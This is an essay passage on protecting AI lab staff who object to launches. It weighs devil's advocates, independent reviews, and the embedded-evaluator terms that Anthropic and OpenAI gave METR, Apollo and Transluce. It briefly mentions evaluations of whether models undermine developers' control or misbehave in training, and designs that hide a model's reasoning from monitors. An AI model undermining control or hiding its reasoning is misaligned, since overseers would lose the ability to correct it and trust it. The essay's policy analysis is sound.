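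The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues doubted that an assigned devil's advocate would help a group as much as a sincere dissenter. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared groups that contained a sincere dissenter with groups in which one person had been told to play the part. The other members knew what the devil's advocate really believed in some groups but not in others. Sincere dissent prompted more original thinking than any version of the role, even when the group knew that the devil's advocate believed what she was arguing. In a related experiment, people who listened to a devil's advocate tended to think of more arguments for their existing views.

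A sincere dissenter makes colleagues wonder why she is taking the trouble to object, and she persists when they answer her. They can listen politely to an assigned critic and then treat the requirement for dissent as met. The experiment comparing the two used students in short discussions, so the size of the effect at a company is unknown. A frightened team also may not have a sincere dissenter. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments found that groups with a devil's advocate did better than groups that simply received an expert's recommendation.

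James Thomson, a former White House official, described a worse problem in 1968. George Ball, a senior diplomat, sincerely opposed the escalation in Vietnam, but the Johnson administration came to treat him as its official devil's advocate. Ball could say what he liked, his colleagues felt they had heard the other side, and the escalation continued. A lab with an official critic at every launch meeting could fall into the same habit, particularly if the critic has real warnings that the lab would otherwise have to answer.

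The role of devil's advocate may be most useful as cover. A researcher with real doubts can volunteer for it, make her case and let colleagues assume she is doing her duty. This would make her somewhat less persuasive, and if the danger is serious, she will eventually need to say that she means it.

### Who writes the review and sets the pay

A manager who controls a researcher's performance review can quietly punish her for objecting. The obvious remedy is to have her reviewed by someone whose own success doesn't depend on the launch. A lab could have senior safety staff review safety researchers and decide their promotions, and it could avoid tying the researchers' bonuses to launch dates. It could also give the safety team its own computing power, so that researchers wouldn't have to ask a product executive for it before testing his model.

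Banks offer some evidence. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored large American banks on the strength and independence of their risk management, partly by comparing the chief risk officer's pay with the chief executive's. Banks that scored well before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less extreme losses during it. But cautious banks may have been more willing to appoint powerful risk officers, in which case their caution would explain both the appointments and the low losses.

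Separate reviews can't remove every conflict of interest. A safety executive at a lab usually owns shares in it, so a delayed launch may cost her money too, and the chief executive still appoints her. NASA's technical authorities also ultimately report to the administrator, who wants missions to launch.

Separating safety researchers from product teams also has a drawback, because engineers tell more to a colleague who sits with them than to an inspector from another department. The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed did their best work when they joined a project early. A company can place safety researchers inside product teams and have someone outside the team decide their pay. The product team can still give feedback on them, as long as a reviewer asks whether a complaint that someone is "difficult" is about her manners or her conclusions.

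### METR inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators can also reduce the career risk of objecting. If an evaluator finds a flaw, no employee has to put her name to the objection. An employee who spots a flaw first can point the evaluator towards it, and the evaluator can then gather the evidence and make the argument.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun work with access much like an employee's. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wanted outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions. The six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA. They can't see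 customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (how a model is built).

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, states that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This matters to an employee with a concern because her employer encourages her to tell these six people things she would normally have to keep from outsiders.

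The exclusion of model architecture could make some safety concerns hard to explain to METR. Mikita Balesni's concern at OpenAI was about designs that would hide a model's reasoning. An Anthropic employee with the same concern could tell METR that a model has become harder to monitor, but perhaps could not explain why without describing its design.

Permission to talk also doesn't guarantee privacy. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, CNA reports. It is unclear whether Anthropic agreed to keep managers from learning who said what. Without such a promise, an employee still has to consider what her boss will think if he hears what she told METR.

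Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly challenge them without revealing what they cover. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier, which includes the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrower work and need approval to publish. Before the final terms were agreed, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' sources.

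METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an earlier project with looser rules, under which Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions affected the support for them. Quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check but argued that the details would have helped others go faster. He also said that the project was separate from the embedded evaluators, so it isn't a test of the October terms.

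The redactions may remove details that would have identified an employee, but they may also remove the fact she wanted people to know.

### OpenAI's approved list

Sam Altman promised in September that evaluators at OpenAI would get "employee-like access" too. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's list of what they may receive, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, includes source code, training data and discussions with the researchers responsible for the work.

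OpenAI's terms for talking to staff are much narrower than Anthropic's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, cites Apollo Research's disclosure that OpenAI approves in advance which employees its evaluators may speak to. If anyone else approaches them, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

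If an employee who isn't on the list thinks OpenAI is hiding a problem and goes to Apollo Research, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in, which reveals that she wants to talk. Going to Apollo is therefore riskier for her than reporting anonymously to OpenAI's own Integrity Line. Employees on the list have it easier, but OpenAI chose them, and it knows that anything an evaluator learned in conversation probably came from one of them.

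*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that also bar Apollo Research from publishing information based on conversations with OpenAI staff unless Apollo can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule is reasonable in that employees can be mistaken and a published rumour could do harm. But when Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm a claim, OpenAI learns what somebody said. If only five approved employees know about it, all five may come under suspicion.

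Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This helps even employees who never speak to Apollo, because they can see in advance what would happen if they did.

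Transluce, a non-profit research lab, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access, and bars Transluce from publishing results about models used only inside the company. The first pilot lasts six weeks.

Transluce's access to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board could help an objector more than anything in OpenAI's policy for employees. Transluce can take disagreements about access or redactions to the committee, which will also receive the full, unredacted report. OpenAI's published policy gives researchers no direct route to the committee. If a researcher's concern falls within the alignment tests that Transluce is reviewing, and Transluce finds the same problem, the concern could reach the board without her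 name on it. A complaint about a rushed launch or an understaffed monitoring team might fall outside the review's scope.

METR's planned work at OpenAI is also limited to a subject the company has agreed to. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards), but will set its own priorities within that run. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but calls it a retreat from what Altman promised. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had dismissed the month before, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly.

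### Who chooses the evaluator?

In all of these arrangements, the company picks its examiners. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will pay for its evaluation by Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and that Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI is covering the computing costs.

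An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors' honesty depends on how they are chosen, paid and checked. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on a trial in which some factories' auditors were instead assigned at random, paid a fixed fee from a common fund and subject to spot checks of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then cut their emissions.

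AI evaluators aren't known to have falsified anything, and a smokestack's emissions are much easier to measure than a model's tendency to deceive. But an evaluator that hopes for a second contract has a reason to side with the company in a close call, which gives an employee with a concern a reason to doubt it. Paying evaluators from a common fund and having someone other than the lab assign them would remove much of that doubt. Giving an evaluator six weeks of access, with a better agreement to negotiate next year, increases it.

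### The case against making it free

Some people would object more often if doing so couldn't hurt their careers, and many of the extra objections would be wrong. Suppose a lab considers 100 releases, of which five are dangerous. When objecting can hurt their careers, staff object to three of the dangerous releases and two of the safe ones, so 60% of their objections are right. When it can't, they object to all five dangerous releases and 20 of the 95 safe ones, so only 20% of their objections are right.

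The lab has caught two more dangerous releases but has also had 18 more false alarms. If each objection takes two weeks to review, the reviews take 50 weeks instead of 10. The extra time would be well worth it if either release might have killed people, but not if the worst outcome was a week of embarrassing news coverage. Executives who see that four in five objections are false alarms may also stop reading them carefully, which could cancel out the benefit of hearing more of them.

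An objection is more convincing when the person making it gives something up. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares there had vested, he gave people a reason to think he meant what he said. A box ticked in a survey shows little about how strongly a researcher holds her view. If labs made objecting completely safe, they would lose this signal of conviction.

I don't think this argument justifies punishing anyone, because the threat of career damage is a bad way to filter objections. It deters people with large mortgages, work visas or unsold shares, whether or not they are right, while a rich researcher with a weak case can still object. Willingness to take the risk is also a sign of conviction, and people can be deeply convinced and wrong.

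Requiring effort is a better way to filter objections. Writing down the evidence, the likely harm and what would change one's mind takes perhaps a day, and is much harder for someone who has no case. NASA's joint paper and the NRC's non-concurrence both require this kind of effort. The lab should take care not to set the bar too high, since early evidence of danger is often only a strange result. A researcher who can show that nobody has had time to find out whether such a result indicates danger should count as having a case.

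Delay is easier to control than false alarms. A lab can set a deadline for answering objections and let inexpensive, reversible steps continue in the meantime. NASA's rule about proceeding at risk makes sense where someone can still stop a launch or withdraw a product. It would be a mistake for a release of model weights, because the company can't get them back once people have downloaded them.

Leaks are the most serious practical worry. Reporters and lawyers want written dissents, and a message with 1,000 signatures has been seen by many people who could leak it. The 2017 travel-ban dissent reached the press while diplomats were still collecting names. When Congress later demanded the Kabul message, Blinken resisted at first, arguing that diplomats would be less candid if they expected politicians to read what they wrote. A lab's lawyers could make the same argument or advise everyone to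 stop writing things down.

Keeping the number of readers small would help, as would removing technical secrets from any version shared more widely. But closing the internal route doesn't reliably keep disputes inside the organisation. In 2016, seven NRC engineers publicly petitioned their own agency, as private citizens, over an electrical weakness at nuclear plants, even though the agency had two formal dissent procedures. A lab with no such procedures should expect more public disputes, and its employees may go to a journalist instead of filing a petition.

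### Designs compared

| Design | Cost it removes | What remains | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate technical authority | Dependence on the project manager for budget and approval | Power of the top executive; friction with colleagues | Moderate: two accident investigations and a few later cases |
| Formal dissent with a written answer | Being ignored without explanation; blame for going over a manager's head | The author is known, and later reviews may suffer | Weak on careers: individual cases and users' own reports |
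| Random "yes" answers | Identification of the person who complained | Little protection for known critics; poor results in small teams | Strong for increasing reports of harassment; untested at AI labs |
| Assigned devil's advocate | Personal blame for disagreeing | Colleagues may discount what she says | Mixed: experiments, mostly with students |
| Reviews and pay set outside the product chain | A worse review or bonus for delaying a launch | Shared financial interest in the company; lost informal contact | Weak to moderate: comparisons between banks |
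| Embedded evaluators, on Anthropic's terms with METR | The breach of confidentiality in telling an outsider; having to argue the case alone | Limits on architecture; uncertain privacy | Too new to judge |
| Embedded evaluators, on OpenAI's terms | Having to argue the case alone, for approved staff | Exposure of unapproved staff who make contact | Too new to judge |
| Evaluators assigned and paid independently | Doubt about whose side the evaluator is on | The company still controls access | Strong for pollution audits; untested at AI labs |
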